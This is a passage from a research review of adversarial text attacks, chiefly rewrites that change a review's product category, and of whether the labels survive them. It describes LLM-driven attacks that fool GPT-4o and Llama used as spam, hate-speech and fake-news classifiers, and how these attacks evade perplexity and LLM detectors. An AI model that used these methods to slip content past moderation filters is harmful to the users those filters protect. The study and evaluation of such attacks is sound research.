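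Whether a category change can pass depends on the check used. A check on meaning should reject it, as a similarity threshold does. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive language models are to prompt changes, counts a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same. This is equivalent to requiring that the label be preserved, so a good category change would pass.

### Cooperating language models against zero-shot classifiers

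In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) divided the loop among several language models. In their Dynamic Deceptor, one model explains why the victim might have labelled the text as it did, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third follows them to rewrite the text. A similarity checker then compares the rewrite with the original. The process runs for up to eight rounds of feedback, and the attacker sees only the victim's label, not its probabilities. Static Deceptor, a version that needs less computation, leaves out the explanation and tailored instructions and tells the rewriting model only whether its last attempt fooled the victim and passed the similarity check.

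Sultana and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two language models from 2024, using them as zero-shot classifiers, which receive a description of the task but no training for it. They attacked only texts that the target model had labelled correctly. The table shows the share of these texts on which the attack succeeded when the same model was both attacker and target.

| Texts | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static |
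|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam by text message | 63.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 25.3% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Fake news | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | 63.1% |

An older attack, which used language models to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase without guidance, never succeeded more than 1.2% of the time, so the feedback and guidance evidently made a large difference. Knowing which model was being attacked mattered less. When GPT-4o attacked Llama-3-70B, it succeeded on 48% to 93% of the texts, depending on the task.

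Sultana and colleagues relied on the similarity checker to keep the meaning unchanged. They set the pass mark at 7 for GPT-4o and at 6 for Llama, which gave scores of 1 or 2 to texts it classed as different and 6 or more to the rest. When they read the rewrites, they found that hateful and toxic texts had become less aggressive and that spam had often lost its links and phone numbers. Some of Static Deceptor's rewrites with Llama were only short fragments of the original, but the checker still gave them high scores.

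Removing the link from a spam message, or the insult from a toxic comment, may leave a text that is hardly spam or no longer toxic. The success rates include these rewrites if they passed the checker. All the attacked texts came from the unwanted class, so a model that just made every text milder would have scored well.

When Sultana and colleagues tested Dynamic Deceptor's successful rewrites on classifiers that had not been used to create them, between 68% and 100% of the rewrites fooled those classifiers too. As with CAT-Gen, some of this transfer may come from rewrites whose original labels were no longer correct.

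Defences did little against Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites. A perplexity filter that wrongly flagged 1% of normal texts missed at least 91% of the rewrites, and a language model told to look for adversarial texts missed at least 95%. Paraphrasing each text before classifying it restored the right answer for 16% to 25% of the spam but for less than 5% of the hateful and toxic texts. Sultana and colleagues attribute the lower figure to language models' tendency to tone down offensive material when they paraphrase it. An attacker's rewrites could be toned down in the same way, which would help them get past even a classifier with no weakness.

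A language model could also change a review's sentiment and still pass a similarity check. If it softened "this knife is garbage" to "this knife may not suit everyone", a similarity checker might well accept the new version, but many readers would hesitate to call it negative.

### People and Llama 3.3 against a lie detector

Rewording an invented story doesn't make it true, so a label for whether a story is true still holds after rewording. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier that predicts this kind of label in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and could tell truthful statements from deceptive ones 78% of the time.

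In one study, 330 participants carried out one attack each, and the language model Llama 3.3 carried out another 330. Both received the same instructions: make a true statement look deceptive to a classifier or a deceptive one look true, keep the meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. They had up to 10 attempts per attack and received the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt. The classifier had labelled all the original statements correctly with at least 80% confidence.

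Another 349 people checked the meaning by rating how realistically each version followed from a short summary of the original statement. Llama's versions were rated as highly as the originals, but the human attackers' versions were rated lower, so Pfründer and colleagues dropped the 70 human versions with the lowest ratings. After this and other exclusions, 223 human attacks and 278 by Llama remained. Pfründer and colleagues also describe older experiments on a sentiment classifier, where the word swaps made by automated attackers failed checks on meaning and grammar more often than those made by humans.

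| Attacker | Deceptive statements that passed as true | True statements that passed as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

The classifier's overall accuracy was almost the same after both attacks, 48% on the human versions and 46% on Llama's, so that measure alone would have hidden the difference between them. Llama's rewrites used more complex language and fewer words about thinking, whichever label was the target. People used fewer such words to make a lie look true and more to make a truth look like a lie.

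Pfründer and colleagues also had Llama paraphrase the statements without any mention of deception. A single ordinary paraphrase made 35.4% of the deceptive statements pass as true, compared with 53.8% for Llama's first deliberate attempt. About two thirds of that first-attempt success therefore needed no attack at all. (Some of it may not even have needed the paraphrase, because a classifier that starts out unusually confident is likely to be less confident about almost any new version.)

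A test of category changes would need the same kind of control, and DoCoGen's rewrites within a category could provide it. The test would also have to report results for positive and negative reviews separately, because a language model's usual style might push a classifier towards one label regardless of the product.

### Fixed rewrites in another style

An attacker doesn't always need feedback from the model under attack. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) used news articles that had been rewritten in advance. GPT-3.5 rewrote fake stories in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. The rewriting was meant to change the style and keep the facts, so the correct label stayed the same.

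The attacks were tested on three small open models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, again with no training for the task. Across three collections of news, the models' accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level. On one collection, the strongest attack reduced LLaMA's accuracy from 86.9% to 37.1%, worse than guessing. The models' confidence scores stayed about the same, so they would not have helped anyone detect the attacks.

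Singh, Goyal and Sharma compared different styles of rewriting by GPT-3.5. Neutral and objective versions did little harm to the models' calibration (the match between their confidence and their accuracy), and accuracy rose slightly on one collection. Sensational and emotional versions cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. The failures therefore depended on the new style, not just on rewriting by GPT-3.5. It is less clear that the models were relying on style to judge truth, because sensational text might have confused them on any task. The researchers suggest testing this by having the models identify the topic of the same rewrites.

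Newer models changed their answers less in a small test. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports results for 50 real entertainment articles before and after a change of style. GPT-5.2 called 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake. The count rose from 1 to 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0 to 1 for Gemini 3 Flash, and stayed at 5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Even GPT-5.2's increase could easily be chance, because its answer changed from real to fake for seven articles and from fake to real for two, and nine coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. The test did not search for the most damaging rewrite of each article, so these models might do much worse against an attack that keeps rewriting to find it.

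### Paraphrase and back-translation in Bangla

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked sentiment classifiers that label comments and other short Bangla texts, mostly from social media, as positive, negative or neutral. They rewrote the texts with versions of BanglaT5, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to paraphrase and translate, rather than a general language model that follows instructions.

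The paraphrase attack rewords each text, and the back-translation attack translates it from Bangla into English and back. Both are meant to preserve the meaning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the old and new texts, as measured by a multilingual sentence encoder. Each attack makes only one attempt per text to fool the classifier.

Ahmed and colleagues first attacked a single BanglaBERT model with no defence. Paraphrases flipped about 13% of its correct predictions, and back-translations flipped 14% to 18%. Their own word-level attack, which masks influential words and has another model fill the gaps, flipped 26% to 31%.

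They then fine-tuned five models on four datasets and trained them adversarially by adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The table shows the average share of correct predictions that each attack still flipped.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
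| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Their own word-level attack | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on all the attack types worked best or tied for best, but the differences were small. Ahmed and colleagues present the training as a defence that recovers robustness, but their figures can't establish this because they had not yet run the same tests on the five models without this training. In the closest available comparison, paraphrases flipped about 13% of the undefended BanglaBERT's predictions and 16.3% of the trained BanglaBERTs', although the second figure covers more datasets. Only their own word-level attack became much weaker, which they attribute partly to its poor replacement words.

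The choice of model affected the attacks' success more than the choice of training did. Paraphrases succeeded 9.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages in general, and BAE's attacks succeeded 40.2% of the time. Against BanglishBERT, which is specifically for Bangla, the rates were 18.9% and 64.2%.

It is also uncertain how many of the successful rewrites kept their sentiment. Back-translation turned one comment's praise of something as extraordinary into the Bangla for "it's unbelievable", and the classifier's label changed from positive to neutral. Ahmed and colleagues consider the meaning intact, but "unbelievable" can express delight or disgust, so neutral is a defensible label. They acknowledge that no human readers checked the labels. The uncertainty is probably greater for BAE, because its replacement words could easily change the opinion.

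### LIBERTy and the choice of what may change

A language model told to change only the product in a review still has to decide what else must change. If a knife becomes a phone case, a complaint about a blunt blade can't stay, but the model could replace it with a complaint about a loose fit or a scratched surface, or simply drop it. Toker and colleagues give the model much less choice by writing down the rules first.

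The LIBERTy framework uses a structural causal model, which is a list of properties, each with an equation that sets its value from the properties that influence it and some random noise. A program draws a value for every property and passes the values to GPT-4o, along with a few facts about an imaginary author (the persona) and an outline for the text (the template). GPT-4o then writes the text at temperature zero, a setting that always takes the most probable next word, so in principle the same inputs give the same text.

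To produce an altered version, the program changes one property and keeps the noise, the persona and the template the same. It recalculates only the properties that depend directly or indirectly on the changed one, and GPT-4o writes the text again. In LIBERTy's set of job applications, for example, gender can influence education and work experience, so changing gender may change those too.

A version for product reviews might have a category $k$, a sentiment $s$ and a detail $d$ that the customer praises or criticises. The detail depends on the other two and on noise $u$:

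$$d = h(k, s, u), \qquad x = G(k, s, d, \text{persona}, \text{template})$$

where $G$ is the language model. Changing the category to $k'$ gives

$$d' = h(k', s, u), \qquad x' = G(k', s, d', \text{persona}, \text{template}).$$

For a positive review, $h$ might return "stays sharp" for a knife and "fits snugly" for a phone case. Changing the category $k$ leaves the sentiment $s$ the same because $s$ does not depend on $k$. If the researchers wanted some products to attract more complaints than others, as happens in real shops, they would have to make $s$ depend on $k$ and then hold $s$ fixed whenever they changed the category.

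Some evidence suggests that writing down the rules gives different results from asking for an edit. Toker and colleagues tested several ways of estimating how much a property affects a classifier. Estimates based on a language model's direct edits had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method, which looked for a similar existing text with the new property. Language models' edits had done better than this kind of matching on CEBaB, an older collection of restaurant reviews with human-written edits. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating a human editor, which differs from following the process that produced the text.

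LIBERTy's three datasets cover job applications, descriptions of illness and interviews with nurses about workplace violence, so none has a sentiment task. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) combines LIBERTy's descriptions of illness with film reviews, but those are ordinary reviews, not generated from a causal model.

The framework can also measure how strongly a classifier reacts to each property, by adding up the changes in its probabilities for all the labels. Toker and colleagues say that some language models, such as GPT-4o, react very little to race, gender and age, perhaps because their developers trained them not to. Most of the figures fit this, but GPT-4o's reaction to race in the nurse interviews was 0.72, the strongest of the five models they tested and well above the true effect of 0.48. The comparison would be simpler for product category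 and sentiment, because the true effect of the category would be zero and any reaction would be a fault.

GPT-4o writes both versions of each text, because a customer's own review comes with no record of the noise behind it. This limits the method's use for studying real reviews. The equations also determine only what GPT-4o is supposed to write, so if it receives $s$ = positive and produces a lukewarm review, the label will be wrong.

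### Changing the category with the sentiment held fixed

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a language model to change a review's product category without changing its sentiment, and then tested a sentiment classifier on the result. The closest is probably *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), in which a language model edited Amazon reviews of 8 to 40 words. Some edits added or removed a negation (e.g. "doesn't work" to "fails"), and others added or removed a reference to the writer (e.g. "Would recommend" to "I would recommend"). The edits were meant to preserve the opinion and its strength. Klein kept an edit only if two language models agreed that it did so and it passed some other checks, which left 58% of the negation edits and 68% of the first-person edits.

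Klein tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property such as sentiment from the numbers inside a language model. The main measure is

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in the score after the edit}}{\text{average gap between the scores of negative and positive reviews}}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that the edit moved the score as far as a complete change of sentiment does. Klein also made placebo edits, which only swapped neutral words for synonyms, to see how far the score moved when nothing important had changed.

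First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Klein linked it to sentiment by selecting training reviews so that 90% of the negative ones and 10% of the positive ones used it. First-person edits then moved the scores of the most accurate probes by 0.06 to 0.25 of the gap. When the training reviews had no such link, the average shift stayed within 0.08 in either direction. The probes had therefore learned to associate first-person wording with sentiment because of how Klein selected the reviews.

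A product category could mislead a classifier in the same way if, say, most phone reviews in its training data were complaints. But changing the product can affect half the sentence, while Klein's edits changed a phrase. Also, a shift of a quarter of the gap would flip the label only for reviews already close to the boundary.

Related studies have changed a brand or a person's name rather than the product category. *The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026) changed the brand in generated reviews from Apple to Samsung and found no effect on the sentiment score. However, it was testing the generator, and the score came from VADER, a program based on a list of emotional words, so there is no obvious reason for the brand to affect the score. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) put different politicians' names into the same sentences and had language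 models judge the sentiment. It used only sentences that made sense with any of the names, whereas few product reviews would still make sense if the product changed.

Language models are more often used to change a passage's sentiment and keep its topic. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) used them to reverse the sentiment of political posts. Each model wrote three versions, chose the best and then classified it, so any weakness in how it judges sentiment could have affected all three steps. *ConspEmoLLM-v2* (2025) used a language model to change the sentiment of tweets about conspiracy theories. The change should not have affected a classifier trained to detect conspiracy theories, since the tweets still promoted them, but the classifier was unreliable on the rewritten tweets until its developers added such rewrites to its training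 data.

The Bangla results could serve as a rough baseline for the missing experiment. They suggest that rewording a text without changing its topic can flip 13% to 18% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions. If category changes flipped 15%, the new product might have had no effect. The attacks by Sultana and colleagues show that a language model can evade another that returns only labels. Their success rates can't be used to estimate a rate for sentiment, though, because each of their tasks let the attacker succeed by making the text milder, which isn't an option when a review has to stay just as angry.

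Static Deceptor cost about 1.5 cents per text with GPT-4o. At that price, rewriting 1,000 reviews for nine other categories each would cost about $135. Paying people to label the sentiment of the 9,000 results would probably cost much more.

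## Whether the sentiment survives the rewriting

CAT-Gen, SMERTI and DoCoGen all keep a review's original label after rewriting it, so the label is wrong if the sentiment has changed. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from human evaluations of the rewrites.

### Human ratings of DoCoGen's rewrites

Calderon and colleagues took 20 reviews, spread evenly over airlines, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and used DoCoGen to generate three new versions of each. Five near-native English speakers then judged the sentiment of every text. Their answers matched the original label 80% of the time for the rewrites and 88% for the unedited reviews.

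The raters therefore disagreed with 12% of the labels before any rewriting took place, perhaps because some star ratings didn't fit the text. Suppose that they disagree just as often with the correct label of a rewrite, and that a share $q$ of the rewrites kept their sentiment. Then

$$0.80 = 0.88\,q + 0.12\,(1 - q),$$

which gives $q \approx 0.89$. On this estimate, DoCoGen changed the sentiment of about one review in ten. The true figure could be lower, because the raters also found the rewrites harder to follow (they scored them 4.0 out of 5 for logic and grammar, against 4.7 for the originals) and may have misread more of them.

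The sample is too small to conclude much more. If the five raters mostly agreed, the margin of error would be roughly 10 points either way for the rewrites and 14 for the originals, so the 8-point gap could be chance. An average of 80% could mean that a fifth of the rewrites clearly changed sentiment, or that the raters disagreed about many of them.

Calderon and colleagues also tested an older generator, from *Control, Generate, Augment*, which matched the intended label only 46% of the time. With two labels, that is about what guessing would achieve. DoCoGen is clearly better, but the older generator wrote new reviews with a given category and sentiment rather than rewriting existing ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much sentiment a typical rewriting program loses.

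### SMERTI's trade-off

Feng and colleagues measured how SMERTI's results changed as they let it replace more of the text. The figures below are averages over its two versions and over Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and news headlines.

| Limit on masking | Share of texts that kept their sentiment | BLEU against the original |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.18 |
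| 80% | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The direction is expected, since a program that replaces more words will replace more words of praise and blame. The exact values deserve less trust because the sentiment was measured with VADER, which is itself a sentiment classifier, based on a list of emotional words. If its label changes after a rewrite, either the sentiment has changed or VADER has made a mistake, and such mistakes are what an attacker wants to cause. VADER could also label a review neutral, so a glowing review that became lukewarm counted as having lost its sentiment even if most people would still call it positive.

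The share of texts that kept their sentiment was 0.67 for Amazon reviews, 0.72 for Yelp reviews and 0.58 for headlines, so an average that includes headlines somewhat understates the result for reviews. SMERTI also did better when the new topic word was a noun than when it was an adjective, which should help when changing the product, since product names are usually nouns.

In a human study using the 40% limit, eight researchers affiliated with the project rated 54 texts, including the originals, from very negative to very positive. A rewrite passed if its average rating fell in the same band (negative, neutral or positive) as the original's. Rewrites from SMERTI's transformer version passed 75% of the time, and those from its recurrent version 58%. These percentages are consistent with 9 and 7 texts out of 12, in which case a single text would change either figure by about 8 points.

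Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the human results and VADER's, and took this as support for the automatic measure. But they calculated it from the averages of five programs, two of which changed the reviews very little and so scored well on both. The correlation is therefore almost no evidence that VADER is right about a particular rewrite.

### Why successful attacks are worse than average

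Even a good average can hide a serious problem, because an attacker doesn't use average rewrites. Suppose, to take an invented case, that 15% of a generator's rewrites change the true label, and that the victim classifier is right about 90% of all texts, whether or not anyone has rewritten them. For 1,000 rewrites, the results would be:

| | Classifier right about the text as it now reads | Classifier wrong about it |
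|---|---|---|
| 850 rewrites that kept their sentiment | 765 failed attacks | 85 real successes |
| 150 rewrites that changed their sentiment | 135 false successes | 15 apparent failures |

An experimenter who assumes that no label has changed will count 220 successes among the 1,000 rewrites. Only 85 of these (8.5% of all rewrites) are real. The other 135 (13.5%) are false, so 61% of the apparent successes are invalid, even though 85% of the rewrites kept their sentiment.

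The classifier's measured accuracy would fall from 90% to 78%, even though it makes exactly as many mistakes on the rewrites as on anything else and so is not vulnerable to changes of category.

In general, if a share $d$ of rewrites change their label and the classifier has accuracy $a$, the invalid share of the apparent successes is

$$\frac{d\,a}{d\,a + (1-d)(1-a)}.$$

This share equals one half when $d = 1 - a$, meaning the generator spoils labels at the same rate as the classifier misclassifies reviews. So the more accurate the classifier, the fewer labels the generator can spoil before most of the successes are false. With a classifier that is right 98% of the time, half the successes would be false if the generator spoiled 2% of its labels, and about nine in ten would be false if it spoiled 15%. The share would be lower if the classifier were less accurate on rewritten text, because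 there would be more real successes.

Searching for the worst rewrite adds to the problem, because the search tends to pick a version whose sentiment has changed. If each of a review's nine rewrites has an independent 15% chance of changing the sentiment, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.85^9 \approx 0.77$. The rewrites probably aren't independent, because some opinions are harder to carry over to any other product.

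### Another reading of CAT-Gen's transfer

CAT-Gen uses this kind of search, and Wang and colleagues kept the original labels without reporting that people had checked them. About half of CAT-Gen's successful rewrites still fooled a retrained classifier, compared with about 15% of TextFooler's. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CAT-Gen's attacks are more meaningful, but rewrites that changed the sentiment would produce the same result, since retraining the classifier can't correct a wrong label.

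It is possible to work out how many changed labels this would take. Let $s$ be the share of CAT-Gen's successes in which the sentiment really changed. On those texts a retrained classifier with its usual accuracy of about 92% would agree with the old label only 8% of the time. On the others, suppose that it recovers as well as it did on TextFooler's texts, and gets about 85% right. Its accuracy in Wang and colleagues' test was 49.3%, so

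$$0.08\,s + 0.85\,(1 - s) = 0.493,$$

and $s \approx 0.46$. The same calculation for the LSTM gives 0.44. If a little under half of the successes had changed their sentiment, CAT-Gen's valid attacks would transfer no better than TextFooler's.

A generator can produce a share that high while spoiling far fewer labels overall. In the invented case, the share reached 61% with a generator that spoiled 15%. If the classifier's accuracy on the selected rewrites was near 78%, about 22 of every 100 reviews were apparent successes, and about 10 of those (46%) had spoiled labels. DoCoGen, a newer program that keeps most of a review's words in place, may have changed the sentiment about that often without any search for bad cases.

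This is an alternative reading of the result, not a finding. Some of the printed rewrites seem to keep their sentiment. In one, a game review becomes praise for a CD that is "so much better" and that the customer will play for hours. Most people would surely call it positive, but the classifier labelled it negative. The gap may instead exist because TextFooler's long search finds weaknesses specific to one network.

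Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern among word-level attacks, and it fits both explanations. TextFooler's texts were the best of those they tested but transferred worst to BERT. Texts from TYC, a white-box attack that did poorly at preserving content and fluency, transferred best. After looking through TextFooler's examples, Xu and colleagues concluded that it changes a text only enough to move it just past one classifier's boundary. That would explain TextFooler's poor transfer, but it doesn't show whether TYC's texts transferred better because they exposed real weaknesses or because they were damaged.

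Experimenters could settle the question for CAT-Gen by having people label a few hundred of its 1,000 successful rewrites, then scoring the retrained classifier only on those that kept their sentiment. If accuracy stayed near 50%, the strong transfer would be real, but if it rose to about 85%, changed labels would account for the difference.

### The same scrutiny for word-level attacks

Replacing words with synonyms is meant to preserve the sentiment label, and for TextFooler it mostly seems to. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers label a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences. On 100 short film reviews, the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. A rater who recognised a sentence from earlier in the mix might have repeated the earlier label, which would inflate that figure. Jin and colleagues also asked whether each altered sentence was similar to the original,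 and the average score was 0.91 out of 1, with "ambiguous" counted as half.

Morris and colleagues, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to the wording of the second question because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. When they instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler scored 3.28 out of 5, and GeneticAttack, which Wang and colleagues call NL-adv, scored 2.70. In one of TextFooler's failures, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

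Tighter similarity limits raised the judges' score for how well TextFooler preserved the meaning of short film reviews from 3.37 to 4.18, but its success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Preserving meaning is a stricter standard than preserving sentiment, so many of the rejected texts may have kept their sentiment. The lower success rate therefore does not show that most of the lost attacks had the wrong label.

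*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about nine word-level attacks on film and business reviews, using only altered texts that had fooled a classifier. Each participant labelled five altered texts mixed with five originals, and never saw two versions of the same text. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts.

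| Attack | Correct sentiment label | Raters saw new grammar errors |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 47.0% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 43.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 50.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 34.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 48.0% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 39.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 16.4% |

TextFooler's 85.9% is not reliably different from the originals' score, even though people gave it only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. For BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to propose words, the raters did little better than chance. Some of those texts had presumably taken on the opposite sentiment, and others had no clear sentiment left, but the survey gave raters no way to report that. The BAE result is also a reason to doubt the method's high success rate in the Bangla tests by Ahmed and colleagues.

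The number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether people gave the right label. One badly chosen word can be enough to change the sentiment. IGA had the best label score of the nine attacks in the survey, but in an example from *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, it replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

People who attack a classifier by hand also often change the sentiment of the text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants replaced words and fooled a sentiment classifier about half the time. A separate group of raters found that only 58% of the successful rewrites kept the original sentiment.

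Xu and colleagues go further and argue that the attacks they tested fool the classifier illegitimately, by flipping the sentiment of the text. They asked crowd workers to judge 50 texts for each attack at each level of strength, half of them originally positive and half negative. Their conclusion that all the methods sacrifice sentiment for success seems too broad, because they also note that for TextFooler and the white-box attack HotFlip, agreement with the original sentiment rose as the attacks became stronger.

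Long reviews keep their sentiment much better than short ones. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people labelled attacked IMDB film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show the contrast with short reviews in *LBA*, which presents a word-level attack that needs only the labels that the target classifier outputs. They checked the attacked texts with GPT-4o and ten volunteers.

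| Reviews | GPT-4o on originals | GPT-4o on LBA's texts | Volunteers on LBA's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (about 20 words) | 91.5% | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| Yelp (about 150 words) | 98.4% | 94.7% | not tested |
| IMDB (about 215 words) | 93.3% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude from the volunteers' answers that LBA fools the classifier while preserving the original meaning. That is fair for the long reviews. On the short ones, the volunteers disagreed with the original label almost 30% of the time, and there is no figure for how often they would have disagreed with it on the unaltered reviews. LBA scored highest of the five attacks compared, but in GPT-4o's ratings of short reviews it led the runner-up by only 0.1 points.

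The difference is probably because long reviews express their sentiment more than once. LBA changed about 14% of the words in the short reviews that GPT-4o rated and about 4% in the IMDB ones. If one word of praise is lost from a 215-word review, a reader will usually find another. CAT-Gen's reviews have at most 25 tokens, so the results for short reviews better indicate how easily its rewrites could lose their sentiment.

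GPT-4o and the volunteers scored each of the five attacks within about four points of each other, although the two tests allowed the attacks different numbers of queries. A language model could therefore do a quick first check. But it is also a sentiment classifier, so if an attack fools both it and the classifier under attack, it will reject a valid example.

### Why perplexity and BLEU-4 cannot settle the matter

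Wang and colleagues measured the quality of CAT-Gen's texts with perplexity and BLEU-4, and neither measure depends on sentiment. A fluent complaint can have as low a perplexity as fluent praise. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggests that fluency can be misleading, because CLARE and BAE, the two attacks with the lowest label scores, also added the fewest noticeable grammar errors. Both attacks use language models to choose words that fit the sentence, so they can replace "wonderful" with "terrible", which fits most of the same sentences but reverses the sentiment.

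BLEU-4 has a different blind spot, because it counts every word equally. Three changes to the knife review illustrate this:

| Change to the knife review | BLEU-4 out of 100 |
|---|---|
| "amazing" becomes "awful", nothing else changes | 95 |
| A flawless change of product (both mentions of "knife" become "case", and "edc" becomes "iphone") | 72 |
| CAT-Gen's actual phone-case review | 57 |

The first change breaks only one sequence of each length, so the fractions are 20/21, 19/20, 18/19 and 17/18. Their product is 17/21, and its fourth root is about 0.95. This is the best score of any of the changes, even though the first change is the only one that attacks the opinion directly.

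SMERTI's BLEU and sentiment scores fell together because it was replacing more of the text. But when two rewrites have the same number of new words, BLEU can't distinguish the one that replaced "knife" from the one that replaced "amazing".

### A sound human test

Raters should see one text at a time, without the original, its star rating or the classifier's prediction, and without knowing whether the text has been altered. Seeing both versions side by side may lead them to judge how similar the texts are, and a review changed to describe a different product should fail that test even if its sentiment is the same. Raters should choose whether the customer's opinion is positive or negative, or answer "cannot tell". Xu and colleagues offered that third option, which saves raters from having to guess when a review no longer makes sense.

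Raters should also score untouched reviews, mixed in with the rewritten ones, because how often they disagree with the labels on those gives the baseline. DoCoGen's 80% would look much worse without its 88% baseline. Each person should see only one version of a review, as in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Xu and colleagues hid control questions with known answers among the texts and dropped workers who got too many wrong. *TCAB* took the median of five workers' scores for each text, which keeps one careless answer from deciding the label.

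Experimenters should sample the successful attacks separately. In the invented case, a random 100 of the 1,000 rewrites would contain about 15 changed labels, and the experimenters could truthfully report that 85% of the rewrites kept their sentiment. But only about 22 of those 100 would be apparent successes. A random 100 of the 220 apparent successes would contain about 61 changed labels, which is the number that matters for the attack. Among the 780 apparent failures, only 15 labels would have changed, or about 2%.

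The samples also have to be larger than most of those used so far. A study would need about 330 texts in each group, assuming one final label per text, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 88% and 80% agreement at the usual 5% significance level. Calderon and colleagues had 60 rewrites and 20 originals.

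## Why a change of category misleads a classifier

A classifier that labels a positive review correctly can label the rewritten version negative, even when readers agree that it is still positive. The classifier may have learned to treat the product's name as a sign of sentiment. It may have applied a word's meaning in reviews of one product to reviews of another. Or the rewriting program may have produced text so odd that little in the classifier's training data resembles it. A single failure rarely shows which cause was responsible, but the three causes produce different patterns across many reviews.

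### Product words that carry sentiment

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is no reason for the label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, found one in Amazon reviews of Kindle books. They used logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the total $s$ into a probability:

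$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

After training on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative sentences, the classifier gave the word "free" a weight of −1.41 because it was common in negative reviews. That weight cuts the odds of a positive label to about a quarter, so a review that would otherwise have a 75% probability of being positive drops to 42%. Free books might be worse on average, which could explain the pattern. But readers who loved a free book are no less pleased because it was free, and the classifier made mistakes on such reviews.

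Film reviews had similar associations between words and ratings. "Film" tended to appear with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. In one classifier, "movie" had a weight of −0.236 and "good" only +0.231, and the classifier labelled "Really good movie" as negative. "Dubbing" had a weight of −0.472, presumably because people mostly mention dubbing when it is bad. This outweighed "good" in a sentence that praised the dubbing.

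A product's name can work in the same way. Take an invented classifier with weights of +1.5 for "amazing", −1.2 for "tired", +0.6 for "knife" and −0.7 for "phone", and zero for everything else. Like Wang and Culotta's classifier, it counts a word once however often it occurs. For a knife review that contains "amazing" and "tired", the total is

$$1.5 - 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.9,$$

which gives a 71% probability of positive. If "phone" replaces "knife", the total is −0.4 and the probability is 40%. The label flips although both sentiment words are still there. With no product word at all, the probability would be 57%.

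This swap lowers the total by 1.3 in any review. It flips every knife review whose probability was between 50% and 79%, but a review at 95% falls only to 84%. Product words therefore matter most when the rest of the review is mixed or lukewarm.

Training can give "phone" a weight even though "amazing" and "awful" are better evidence, because many reviews contain no obvious word of praise or blame. If two thirds of the phone reviews in the training data are complaints, "negative" is a good guess for an unclear one, and a negative weight on "phone" reduces the training error. CAT-Gen's sentiment data has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews overall, but that would not have ruled this out. For example, a training set with 65 positive and 35 negative knife reviews, and 35 positive and 65 negative phone reviews, has 100 of each label and still links both products to sentiment.

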